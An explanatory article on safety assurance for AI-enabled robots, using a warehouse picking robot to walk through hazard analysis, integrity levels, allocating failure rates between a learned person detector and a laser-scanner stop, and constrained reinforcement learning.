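# Safety assurance for systems that combine AI and robots: designing safe components and checking the whole system

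## Components, systems and the two ways to seek safety

Safety assurance means justifying, with evidence, a claim that a machine is acceptably safe. Engineers who do this for aircraft, nuclear plants, trains and factory robots usually write down what each part must do, build the part to that description and then check it. This method fits robots that use artificial intelligence (AI) badly, because some of their parts learn their behaviour from data, and nobody has written down in full what those parts will do.

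The dangers that engineers worry about have also changed. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) divides the history of robot safety into three stages. For industrial robots, the main concern was component failure. For collaborative robots, which work next to people, it was the force of physical contact. For AI robots, it is unsafe decisions in open surroundings that the robot can only partly observe. The older concerns remain, since an AI robot can still have a faulty brake.

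A manufacturer therefore has to choose whether to try to make every part safe, to check and protect the finished robot, or to do some of each.

### A picking robot in a warehouse

An imaginary robot on wheels picks boxes from shelves in an aisle where people also walk. A person detector marks people in camera images. A task planner, which is a language model, turns an order into steps: go to bay 6, take two boxes of filters, bring them to packing. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, moves the arm. A motion controller converts the desired movements into motor commands. Separately from these parts, a laser scanner near the floor measures the distance to whatever is around the robot. If anything enters a set zone, a stop circuit halts the motors regardless of what the other parts are doing. The detector, the planner and the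 arm's model are learned components, while the controller, the scanner and the stop circuit are conventional.

Each of these is a component, meaning a part that someone designs, tests or sells as a unit. The system is the complete robot in its task and surroundings, including the people near it and those who operate it. Analysts partly choose where a system ends. In the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a hazard analysis method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) call a system an abstraction that the analyst conceives, and advise drawing its boundary around whatever the designers have some control over. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) warn that many accidents come from drawing the boundary too narrowly, around the mechanism and its direct users. In the warehouse, a supervisor who shortens the picking schedule changes how many people are in the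 aisle and how fast they walk, which analysts will miss if they leave the supervisor out of the system.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. For the picking robot, one hazard is that the arm moves fast while a person is within reach. This description names no part of the system. Leveson and Thomas insist on this because "brake failure" is only a possible cause of a hazard, and an analyst who starts from it will overlook the other causes. Christian Kästner's textbook chapter *Safety* describes a similar hazard, in which a delivery robot goes too fast on the pavement while not recognising pedestrians. The cause could be a misjudged speed for the conditions, a wrong prediction by the pedestrian detector, a bug in the speed controller or a fault in the brakes.

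The European Union's Machinery Regulation uses "hazard" differently, to mean a potential source of injury or damage to health, so a picking robot's arm would count as one even while idle. Treating a hazard as a state is more useful for design, because a designer cannot remove the arm but can keep it slow when someone is near.

Negating the hazard gives a safety goal, here that the arm must stay below a set speed while a person is within reach. Leveson and Thomas add a second kind of goal for when the hazard occurs anyway. In this example, the robot would have to detect the person and stop before contact. Engineers can calculate the speed limit and how soon the robot must stop, but how rare violations must be is partly a social question, since no machine is free of risk. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk by how often harm occurs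 and how severe it is, and calls a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates for that use.

The scanner and the stop circuit together perform a safety function, an action that exists to prevent harm. The stop puts the robot into a safe state, a condition it can enter without hurting anyone when something fails. For a warehouse robot, this usually means standing still. *Safe-ROS* (2025), which describes a protective layer for an inspection robot in a nuclear setting, points out that safe states depend on the surroundings. A picking robot that stops is still dangerous if it blocks a fire exit, or if it lets go of a heavy box above someone's head when the power fails.

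All such claims apply to an operating domain, which is the stated set of places, conditions and tasks for which the manufacturer or operator claims safety. The same robot can pose different safety problems in different domains. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, imagine the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so limits on contact force matter most. In the factory the people at risk are mainly maintenance staff, and the most important measure may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

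A part that works exactly as designed can still cause problems outside the domain it was designed for. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental firm in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars onto ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the devices and disabled the cars, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

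Bloomfield and Rushby argue that assurance requires good reasons to believe that a system will never show a given harmful behaviour, or will show it only very rarely, with "rarely" given a number, such as once in a million demands. They welcome the many efforts to make AI more reliable, but hold that a more reliable robot is still not assured until someone justifies that bound.

### Why a reliable part does not make a safe robot

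Reliability is how consistently a part meets its specification. Safety concerns what happens to people, and either can exist without the other.

Suppose the person detector is required to find standing adults within eight metres in 99.9 percent of test images, and it does. A worker kneels behind a pallet to pick up a label. The detector misses her but still meets its specification, which doesn't mention kneeling. The scanner detects her and triggers the stop on time, but its zone is sized for the braking distance of a lightly loaded robot, and today's load is heavy. The robot hits her even though every component worked to specification. On another day, the camera cable comes loose and the detector fails outright. The controller gets no signal, the robot stops, and the only loss is a late order.

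In his slides on hazard analysis, John Thomas (2016) calls the injury "unsafe but not unreliable" and the loose cable "unreliable but not unsafe". His example from practice is the Boeing 787, whose lithium batteries caught fire. According to Leveson and Thomas, the manufacturer had estimated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, then two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. An environmental control system was meant to clear smoke from the aircraft by opening valves. The battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered that system, so the valves did not move. The software had met all its requirements, but Thomas judged the requirements themselves to be unsafe.

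Making a part more reliable can make its failures more harmful. Kästner borrows an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, a tank of flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls burst less often, but when they do, the pressure is higher and the explosion worse. A tank with thinner, less reliable walls and a relief valve can be safer. In the warehouse, an operator might likewise run the robot faster because the detector had improved, and each remaining miss could then do more damage.

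Reliability still matters. *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, written by a reliability engineer with more than thirty years in the field, accepts Leveson's separation of the two properties but still sees an indirect correlation. That seems right for parts that carry a safety function. If the stop circuit sticks one time in fifty, choosing its zone well makes little difference. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many of the worst recent accidents came from interactions among working parts, but that today's learned AI components are unreliable enough to be a significant source of component failure too.

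### Designing the parts, or judging and protecting the whole

One approach is to design each part for safety: designers start with what the robot must not do, divide that requirement among the parts and hold each part to its share. In the conventional form, as the National Academies describe it, engineers allocate risk targets to subsystems and components. An integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, then sets how strict the testing, redundancy and design constraints must be. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby call the corresponding view the trustworthiness perspective. Its followers seek assurance of the AI element itself through careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and automated examination.

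Designing safe components has several advantages. A part that rarely does the wrong thing leaves fewer errors for the rest of the system to catch. Components are also products, and a supplier has to state what a detector is good for before knowing which robot will use it. Some hazards also can't be recognised by any simple protective device. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a robot that hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old or leaves a blanket on a space heater. A laser scanner measures distance, so it can't recognise either hazard. If the picking robot is about to pack bleach next to ammonia, the planner, or something with about as much information, has to recognise the danger.

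The weak point of assuring a component separately is that its safety depends on the context in which it is used. McDermid and colleagues discuss a provision in the car industry's standard ISO 26262 that lets a supplier analyse a part independently of its use. One of them advised on applying it to a flat electric motor. A car might have one at each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or motors at the back only. Covering every arrangement turned out to be harder than analysing one actual design. A person detector has a wider range of possible uses than a motor, so covering them all would be harder still.

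The other approach assesses and protects the whole system, on the grounds that hazards belong to the system. Leveson, in a Communications of the ACM column, writes that engineers can usually trace a system's hazards down to the behaviour of its components, but cannot conclude that the whole is safe by showing that each component is safe in isolation. Bloomfield and Rushby's own dependability perspective applies this approach to AI by placing as little trust as possible in the learned parts and surrounding them with less complex systems, some of them conventional. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) likewise argues for a separate layer that monitors the robot and can override its actions.

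It also changes what an assessor measures. According to *Physical AI* (2026), an assessment should distinguish the action the model proposes, the command the robot accepts and applies, and the physical state that results. The arm's model might propose a fast reach, the controller might pass on a slower one, and the arm might still overshoot because the box is heavy. Someone who tests only the model would see the proposed reach but miss the slower command and the overshoot.

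Protecting the whole system is also difficult, because a guard needs some information about the world. The laser scanner only needs to measure distance, but a guard that has to tell a child from a trolley needs its own learned perception, which someone must then assure. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this and conclude that both perspectives are necessary. They see a spectrum between the two, and a robot's place on it depends on how much its safety argument relies on the AI behaving well.

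### Where and when

Safety work can vary in where it happens, on a part or on the whole system, and in when it happens, from the start of design or after the parts have been integrated. All four combinations exist. People often describe the choice as building safety in or bolting it on, which combines these two questions into one.

| | From the start | After integration |
|---|---|---|
| On a component | Train the arm's model under a limit on speed near people | Retrain the model after a test in which the arm swung at a kneeling worker |
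| On the whole system | Choose the robot's architecture and the aisle layout from a hazard analysis | Add a guard, or an acceptance test, shortly before delivery |

Training under safety constraints is a way to make a component safer early in development. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting of the US National Science Foundation, raises the question of whether safety should enter a model as a constraint, a loss term or an architectural choice. A loss term is a penalty that training weighs against success at the task, so enough extra speed can outweigh some extra violations. A constraint sets a limit that task success cannot override, at least if training manages to satisfy it. An architectural choice builds the restriction into the structure of the model.

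Patching changes the same component at a later stage. Sinha and colleagues describe red-teaming for robots, in which testers look for instructions or scenes that make a model misbehave, and developers then retrain the model on what the testers found. They consider it an open question how far this retraining can improve safety without reducing the model's general competence.

Early work on the whole system starts with a hazard analysis, which then shapes the design. Leveson and Thomas recommend beginning while the robot is still a concept, because changes cost little then. For the warehouse, the analysis might lead to a stop circuit that doesn't depend on any learned part, or to aisles that people and robots never use at the same time, which removes the hazard without AI. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, rate eliminating hazards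 this way far above redundancy and protection systems, which they place among the least effective and most costly measures. They base this ranking on an earlier book by Leveson and give no new measurements, but their example of air traffic control is persuasive. They attribute its safety to designers who divided the sky into sectors with few, tightly controlled handovers and kept aircraft far apart. The Machinery Regulation makes the same preference law. Manufacturers must first eliminate hazards or minimise risks by design, then add protective measures for what remains, and then inform users of the risk that is left.

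The last combination is a guard or a test at the end. The layer in Safe-ROS is a guard that can supervise a robot whose other components nobody has verified. Its developers tried it on a single requirement, that the robot stop when too close to an obstacle, and formally verified the function that enforces this. They say a full safety argument would also have to define the safe states, the recovery procedures and the tolerance to faults. A guard can also be planned from the start. If the picking robot's designers plan for the scanner from the first day, they can leave room for it near the floor and match the top speed to the braking distance, whereas if they add it in the last week, they have to mount it wherever the finished chassis has a free surface.

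Some of the apparent disagreement is about timing, on which the two camps are close. Sinha and colleagues call it a misconception that developers can address safety after they have built a capable robot. Leveson objects just as firmly to designing the software before writing the safety requirements. EIC Communities' *DPS policy brief AI in robotics* (2026), the outcome of European workshops with industry and academia, recommends building resilience into the design of "systems and subsystems" and not only adding it after training or deployment, but it does not choose between the component and system levels. Developers still need to work on safety after the design stage because, as Kästner notes, no method of hazard analysis can guarantee that it finds every hazard. Any hazards it misses will show up only in the assembled robot, if they show up at all.

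### What changes when a component learns

For a given target and load, a motion controller must settle the arm within a specified distance and time, and an engineer can check the program against that specification. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for a person detector, because nobody can define what a person looks like in pixels, so developers supply labelled pictures instead. Kästner concludes that learned models lack meaningful functional specifications, and that it may be unclear what a correct output is. This affects the first approach most directly, because engineers need a specification to design a component to a safety goal. The National Academies observe that, for this reason, existing techniques against design errors in ordinary software are generally incompatible with machine learning.

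Engineers also can't determine a learned component's errors from its design. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model makes few mistakes on its training examples. It rarely eliminates every mistake, and success on those examples doesn't guarantee success on new images. Inspecting the numbers doesn't reveal which images the model will get wrong. The National Academies compare an error rate of 5 percent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with the failure rates below one in a billion that safety standards can require of critical subsystems. They consider 5 percent excellent performance on ImageNet. The comparison is rough, because mislabelling a photograph is not the same as failing a safety function, but a detector's error rate could be many thousands of times lower than 5 percent and still be too high for such a standard.

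Learned components also remove the explicit boundaries between parts. When a planner sends a controller a written step, an engineer can inspect the message. Sinha and colleagues note that mismatches at such an interface can produce unsafe behaviour that neither part would generate alone. They add that vision-language-action models replace these hand-made boundaries with representations that emerge in training. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues against counting a large model as a single component and assuming that this removes the interactions. The interactions still occur inside the model, where they are hard to inspect.

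A learned component also changes when its developers retrain it. The new version keeps its name and connectors, but it may behave differently anywhere, including in situations unrelated to the retraining. The Machinery Regulation covers part of this problem. It forbids changes to a machine's settings or rules, including during a learning phase, where they could lead to a hazardous situation, and it requires the control system of a self-evolving machine to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. If a manufacturer retrains the picking robot's model after the incident with the kneeling worker, the training run may cost less than the checks that follow. The earlier tests with people who were standing, walking or carrying boxes used the old model, so someone has to find out which results still hold.

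## From system hazards to component requirements

Deciding which old test results still count after a model is retrained requires knowing what the model had to achieve. Engineers work this out by listing the system's hazards, rating how badly each could hurt someone and how often people come near it, and setting a safety goal. Then they choose an architecture, which determines which parts protect people from the hazard, and give each part a share of the goal.

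### Rating the hazard

For machinery, engineers usually follow two international standards, ISO 12100 on risk assessment and ISO 13849 on the safety-related parts of control systems. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains the procedure. Designers first define the machine's limits, which include its space, its working life and its uses, along with reasonably foreseeable misuse such as a worker taping over a sensor. They then look for hazards in every phase of the machine's life. For example, a picking robot may be harmless while it picks but dangerous to a technician clearing a jammed box. At this stage the designers assume that no protective measures exist, so that they don't underestimate a hazard because they already plan to add a scanner.

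For each safety function, ISO 13849 then sets a required performance level, from a (lowest risk) to e (highest). The level depends on whether the usual injury is irreversible, whether people enter the danger zone often or stay there long, and whether they could get out of the way.

For the picking robot's stop, severity and avoidance are easy to judge, because a fast arm with a heavy box can maim someone and moves too quickly for a person beside it to step away. Exposure is less clear. According to DGUV, exposure is frequent if people enter the zone more than once every 15 minutes or spend more than a twentieth of the operating time there. If the robot meets a person twice an hour, exposure stays below both thresholds as long as the two encounters together last no more than three minutes, and the required performance level is d. If each encounter lasts two minutes, the total is four minutes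 and the required level rises to e, which is ten times stricter. A supervisor could therefore raise the required level just by changing the picking schedule.

Designers may lower the result by one level if they can show that a hazardous event is improbable, for example from the accident record of comparable machines. Few machines are comparable to a robot with a newly trained model, so this reduction is hard to justify.

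### Integrity levels in numbers

Each level covers a range of failure rates. ISO 13849 has five performance levels, and IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SIL). The figures below come from DGUV's guide and from an overview by the software company itemis. In this notation, 10⁻⁶ means one in a million.

| ISO 13849 level | IEC 61508 level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures per demand (IEC 61508, rare demands) |
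|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | SIL 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| c | SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| d | SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| e | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| none | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

The last column is for functions that act at most once a year, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. The stop function of a robot that meets people twice an hour acts far more often, so the hourly rates apply to it.

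A stop works only if every part in its chain works, so engineers add up the parts' dangerous failure rates. Suppose the scanner fails dangerously 3 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, the logic 10⁻⁷ times and the motor cut-off 4 × 10⁻⁷ times. The total is 8 × 10⁻⁷, which is within level d. If the arm also needs a brake that adds 3 × 10⁻⁷, the total rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and the function drops to level c. The result therefore depends on which parts the definition of the safety function includes. DGUV gives the example of a guard door that stops five drives when opened. If only two of the drives can hurt a person standing there, the guide recommends defining the function around those two, so the failure rates of the other three are not counted.

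These rates cover random hardware failures, such as a worn relay. As itemis points out, nobody can put a meaningful probability on systematic faults, such as a bug or a mistake in the specification, so IEC 61508 also sets requirements on the development process for each level. A trained detector's misses fit neither category well, since they don't come from wear and no code review would reveal them.

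The standards have only begun to cover AI software. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) notes that the revised standard has no specific requirements for software that uses AI. A draft of the next edition of IEC 61508, which the British standards body BSI has published for comment, covers some classes of AI software, though it covers one of them only in combination with a separate technical specification. The new edition is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page.

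### Looking for unsafe commands

A low failure rate is of little use if the safety function itself is wrong. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849 requires designers to specify what triggers each function, what the machine must then do, how quickly, and how often they expect this to happen. Designers still need a way to check whether these specifications are right.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), described in the handbook by Leveson and Thomas, is one way to derive component requirements from system hazards. It treats safety as a control problem. Analysts name the losses and hazards, then diagram which controllers command what and what feedback they get. They examine each command for ways it could lead to a hazard. A command can be unsafe if it is missing, given when it shouldn't be, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it ends too soon or lasts too long. Analysts record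 each finding with the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. The context is essential because a command that was unsafe in every context would not be in the design. Finally, they ask how each unsafe command could come about.

The picking robot's stop circuit sends the command "stop" to the motors. This command is relevant to two hazards: an arm moving fast near a person and a blocked escape route.

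| Type of error | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The circuit does not stop the motors while a worker reaches through the shelf from the next aisle | Fast arm near a person |
| Present | The circuit stops the motors while the robot stands across a fire exit during an evacuation | Blocked escape route |
| Too late | The circuit stops the motors after a person has come closer than the loaded robot's braking distance | Fast arm near a person |
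| Ends too soon | The circuit releases the motors while a worker who has climbed onto a pallet is still within reach | Fast arm near a person |

The worker on the pallet shows how the last step works. The scanner measures in a flat plane just above the floor. When she climbs up, her feet leave that plane, so the zone counts as empty and the arm starts again, even though no part has failed. The new requirement is that the robot must stay still until someone who can see the whole area presses a reset button. The late stop leads to a different requirement, that the size of the scanner's zone must take the weight of the load into account, and a more reliable scanner would not meet either requirement.

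Sometimes the remedy is another controller. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies STPA to software with learned parts. In one of its examples, pilots may not check distances reliably, so designers might add an automatic warning. The analysts then repeat the process with the warning system in the diagram, because it can give unsafe commands too.

Learned controllers complicate the method. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to controllers trained by trial and reward, argues that its steps map clearly onto engineered components but have to be reinterpreted for a trained neural network. For example, the model controlling the picking robot's arm outputs a stream of small movements, so analysts have to decide what counts as one command and when it begins. With a planner, the difficulty is more often the content of a command. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted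 Mammography Support* (2026) includes inappropriate content among the ways a command can be unsafe, and a language model might well send a clear, well-timed instruction to pack bleach next to ammonia.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, such as fault tree analysis, STPA found all the causes the older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They developed STPA themselves, and their handbook gives no counts, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. But an analyst who looked only for broken parts would have missed the worker on the pallet. STPA analyzes the worst case and does not estimate how often anything happens, a limit that matters for the next step.

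### Dividing the goal between the detector and the scanner

Suppose the safety goal is at most 10⁻⁶ strikes per hour, and the robot meets a person twice an hour. That allows 5 × 10⁻⁷ strikes per encounter. The person detector should slow the robot down, and if it misses the person, the scanner should still trigger the stop. Suppose the scanner stop fails on 1 demand in 1,000. If the two fail independently, which is a strong assumption, and the detector misses a fraction *m* of encounters, then:

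strikes per hour = 2 × *m* × 10⁻³

To meet the goal, *m* must be at most 5 × 10⁻⁴, or one miss in 2,000 encounters. If the designers leave out the scanner, they lose its factor of 10⁻³, and *m* must be at most 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one miss in 2 million. Confirming that rate would also take millions of test encounters. The requirement on the detector becomes a thousand times stricter even though the detector, the aisle and the people are the same. A supplier whose detector misses one encounter in 10,000 therefore can't say whether it is good enough without knowing whether the system includes the scanner. That miss rate is a fifth of the limit with the scanner but 200 times the limit without it.

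The allowed miss rate also depends on the number of encounters. If the robot runs day and night and the warehouse lets people into the aisle only twice a day, the detector and its scanner together can be allowed to miss about one encounter in 80.

The scanner's figure of 1 in 1,000 is a probability per demand, whereas ISO 13849 uses rates per hour. Converting between them requires knowing how long a fault stays hidden. If the stop develops a dangerous fault 10⁻⁶ times an hour and a technician tests it every 2,000 hours, a fault goes unnoticed for 1,000 hours on average, so the stop is out of action for a thousandth of the time. While it is out of action, the detector is the only protection. At one miss in 2,000, the robot would then hit someone about once every 1,000 hours, a thousand times more often than the goal allows. Frequent self-tests are therefore as important as reliable hardware.

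Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe a version of this step that uses logic instead of the probabilities in the warehouse example. They start from the set of safe states and work backwards through the controller to find what information about the surroundings it needs to keep the system in that set. This becomes the requirement on perception, and it usefully separates dangerous errors from harmless ones. If the robot must brake when a person is 2 metres away, a detector that reports her at 5 metres when she is at 4 does no harm, but one that reports her at 3 metres when she is at 2 is dangerous. Rueß and Burton say that engineers still need suitable simplified models of the surroundings before they can use the approach in practice.

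A component's requirement can also be a limit on where and when the system operates. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, study a self-parking car. Starting from the hazard of hitting a pedestrian, they use a fault tree, a diagram that traces an event back through its causes, to find conditions that affect the object detector, such as fog, low light and the angle of the sun. They turn these conditions into measurable limits, then refine the limits with rules that an algorithm learns from simulations. Someone needs to check such rules, because one of them excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h in certain light and fog, while another readmits speeds above 56.64 km/h in the same light and fog if rain stays below a threshold.

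Requirements derived in one of these ways are also the starting point for AMLAS, a method for arguing that a learned component is safe.

### From images to encounters

The detector's requirement is a miss rate per encounter, but developers usually measure accuracy per image. Suppose the detector misses the person in 1 percent of images, the camera takes ten images as the robot approaches, and one sighting is enough to slow the robot down. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing her in all ten is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If they are fully correlated, so that the detector sees her in either every image or none, the chance is 10⁻². The requirement of 5 × 10⁻⁴ lies between these extremes, so per-image accuracy alone doesn't show whether the detector meets it.

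The answer depends on how the misses cluster. In every row of the table, the detector misses 1 percent of images overall. The last three rows assume that all the misses occur in a small share of hard encounters, such as those with kneeling people.

| Where the misses occur | Encounters missed entirely | Strikes per hour, with the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all images | 10⁻²⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²³ |
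| In 2% of encounters, in half of the images | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| In 1.25% of encounters, in 80% of the images | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| In 1% of encounters, in every image | 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The detectors in the first two rows meet the goal of 10⁻⁶, and those in the last two miss it.

Some clustering of misses is normal. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that a trained network which no longer learns always gives the same answer to the same image. Its errors are therefore systematic, and the only randomness is in which images it receives. Pai defines the network's failure probability as the combined probability of all the inputs it gets wrong. Ten pictures of the same kneeling woman, taken within a second or two, are nearly the same input, so a detector that misses her in one will probably miss her in the others. The miss rate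 also depends on both the detector and the aisle, and will rise if the robot moves to a warehouse where people kneel more.

An accuracy score may also measure the wrong things. If the detector first spots a person in the tenth image, the robot may not have time to brake. A detector that reports a person in every image never misses anyone, but it would keep the robot from doing any work.

### An aircraft example

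Pai, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, carries out the whole derivation for a system that helps pilots while an aircraft taxis. The system uses a camera and a neural network to detect No Entry signs and alerts the crew if the aircraft gets too close to one. Aviation engineers normally assign failure probabilities only to hardware and rely on a strict development process for software, but Pai assigns one to the neural network too.

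The pilots already watch for the signs, and the alert is a backup in case something distracts them. An earlier safety assessment therefore rated the loss of the alert as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows a rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree allocated 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. An aircraft encounters two signs on an average flight, so Pai uses half of this, 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

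The time available sets the number of images. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or about 15 metres a second, the pilot takes three seconds to react, and the network has to detect signs from up to 85 metres away. On these figures the aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 more while it brakes, which leaves little more than a second for detection. The network processes 12 images in its time window, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6. It overlooks the sign if there are 7 or more misses. If each image is an independent trial with a miss probability *p*, then:

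P(overlooked sign) = Σ C(12, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 7 to 12

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* images are misses. The sum reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, so the network must find the sign in at least 90 percent of the test images that contain one. At exactly 0.1, the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the allowance. To bound the gap between measured and true performance with a small margin, Pai calculates a need for at least 26,393 independent samples.

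Ninety percent is a surprisingly mild requirement for a safety system. It can be this low partly because the pilot does the job that the scanner does in the warehouse, and partly because the formula treats the 12 images as independent. Pai concedes that they are not, since they show the same scene moments apart, but argues that the formula serves only to set requirements. Developers must then use realistic, correlated images to verify the component against all the requirements, including the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ on overlooked signs.

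That defence works only if developers test for overlooked signs. A network that missed one sign in ten in all 12 images could still score 90 percent per image, yet it would overlook signs at 500 times the permitted rate. Conversely, a network that detected each sign in exactly 6 of its 12 images would score only 50 percent but never overlook a sign. A high score per image is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for safety, although it is a useful training target. Pai also leaves out false detections and admits that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

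### What engineers cannot allocate

These calculations omit any hazard that nobody listed, however often it occurs. The goal of 10⁻⁶ strikes per hour, for example, covers only an arm hitting a person. If nobody considered that a box might slide off the shelf after the robot takes the one beside it, no component has a requirement to prevent this, and the robot can meet every figure above while boxes fall on people. Rueß and Burton recommend that developers look for as many new unsafe situations as they can for a given effort, but they say it is unclear how developers could tell when they have collected enough.

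Some tasks also have no correct behaviour that anyone can specify. Rueß and Burton use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified. One cause of such gaps is that designers hand over decisions that used to rely on human intuition or ethical judgement. With the person detector, somebody can look at the picture afterwards and check whether there was a person in it. But suppose a worker holds out her hand towards the arm. She may want the box, or she may be warning the robot off, and two experienced colleagues might disagree about which. Without an agreed right answer, engineers can't count the planner's errors or assign it a permissible error rate. They can still require the arm to stay slow while her hand is within reach, whatever she means.

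## Training a robot's AI model to behave safely

In a conventional controller, an engineer can write a rule such as "stay slow while a hand is within reach" in a few lines of code, then read and test them. A vision-language-action model has no such lines, so its developers can influence it only indirectly, by choosing which behavior to reward in training, supplying examples and written rules, and adding mechanisms that flag input unlike the training data.

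Developers train a robot's AI model to behave safely because a distance sensor can't recognise some hazards, such as bleach packed next to ammonia. Suppose a kitchen robot hands a hot pan to a four-year-old. A distance limit strict enough to prevent the burn would also prevent every other handover, because the robot has to come close to a person to hand over anything. The system has to recognise the child, the heat and what will happen if she takes the pan, which in an ordinary home requires a learned model.

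### Training under a limit on safety cost

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions, usually in simulation, and training adjusts it to collect more reward for completing tasks. Constrained training adds a second count, the safety cost, which rises each time the robot does something on a list of unsafe acts. Developers then look for the model that solves:

maximise *R* = E[Σ γᵗ *r*ₜ], subject to *C* = E[Σ γᵗ *c*ₜ] ≤ *b*

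Here *r*ₜ and *c*ₜ are the reward and the cost at step *t*, γ is a number just below 1 that gives later steps less weight, E means the average over many runs, and *b* is the limit on the average cost.

Training improves a model by pushing a single number upwards, so developers combine the two quantities with a Lagrange multiplier, λ:

*L* = *R* − λ(*C* − *b*)

The multiplier λ sets how heavily unsafe acts are penalized. Training alternates between adjusting the model to increase *L* and adjusting λ, which rises while the average cost is above *b* and falls, though never below zero, while the cost is below *b*. Suppose a shortcut close to a shelf earns 1 extra unit of reward but adds 2 to the cost. At λ = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.2, so the model still gains by taking the shortcut, but once λ passes 0.5 the penalty exceeds the extra reward. If the multiplier were fixed, developers would have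 to guess the right value in advance.

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a model for a mobile household robot. They trained and tested it in a simulator with 150,000 generated indoor scenes. The robot had to find an object in one of several rooms, pick up an object in front of it, or do both in turn. The cost rose when, for example, the robot got stuck in a corner, hit something it had seen earlier but could no longer see, damaged fragile items next to its target, knocked a knife off the edge of a table or touched a lit stove. They set *b* at a fifth of the cost reached by FLaRe, an earlier method that trains only for task success.

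| Training method | Find: success, cost per run | Pick up: success, cost | Find and pick up: success, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 43.0%, 13.5 | 86.0%, 10.3 | 14.0%, 14.0 |
| Reward only (FLaRe) | 82.2%, 12.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 |
| Reward minus a safety penalty | 75.0%, 4.8 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 45.0%, 18.2 |
| Limit with a Lagrange multiplier | 86.5%, 1.9 | 92.8%, 0.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

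The total cost across the three tasks was 83.58 percent lower than with FLaRe, and success was about 3 percentage points higher on average. The simple penalty also reduced the total cost, but it caused many tasks to fail.

The training scenes mattered at least as much as the mathematics. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same constraint in one-room scenes without the built-in hazards, the safety cost on the object-finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0, slightly worse than with the simple penalty, and success fell to 64.5 percent. A constraint can only act on hazards that come up during training, so someone still has to think of those hazards in advance.

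Limiting the average cost also does not limit the worst case. For the finding task, the limit *b* was about 2.3. A robot that brushes a wall twice in every run meets this limit, and so does one that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and then rams a door 200 times in the hundredth. By Markov's inequality, an average of 2.3 guarantees only that at most 23 percent (2.3 divided by 10) of runs have a cost of 10 or more. The trained model did much better in the test runs whose distribution Zhang and colleagues plotted. No run had a cost above 10, and the worst was a thirty-fifth as bad as FLaRe's worst. But the training does not enforce this result, which was observed in a finite set of runs.

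When the researchers changed the colours, lighting or materials in the scenes, even the average safety cost of finding an object exceeded the limit in every case. It ranged from 2.5 to 3.2, still roughly a quarter of FLaRe's cost or less.

The method would also work poorly for the warehouse goal of 10⁻⁶ strikes per hour. Developers could count strikes separately and set *b* to 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter. But training estimates the average from simulated encounters, and a model close to the limit would hit someone only once in two million of them, so there would be almost no strikes to use in adjusting the multiplier.

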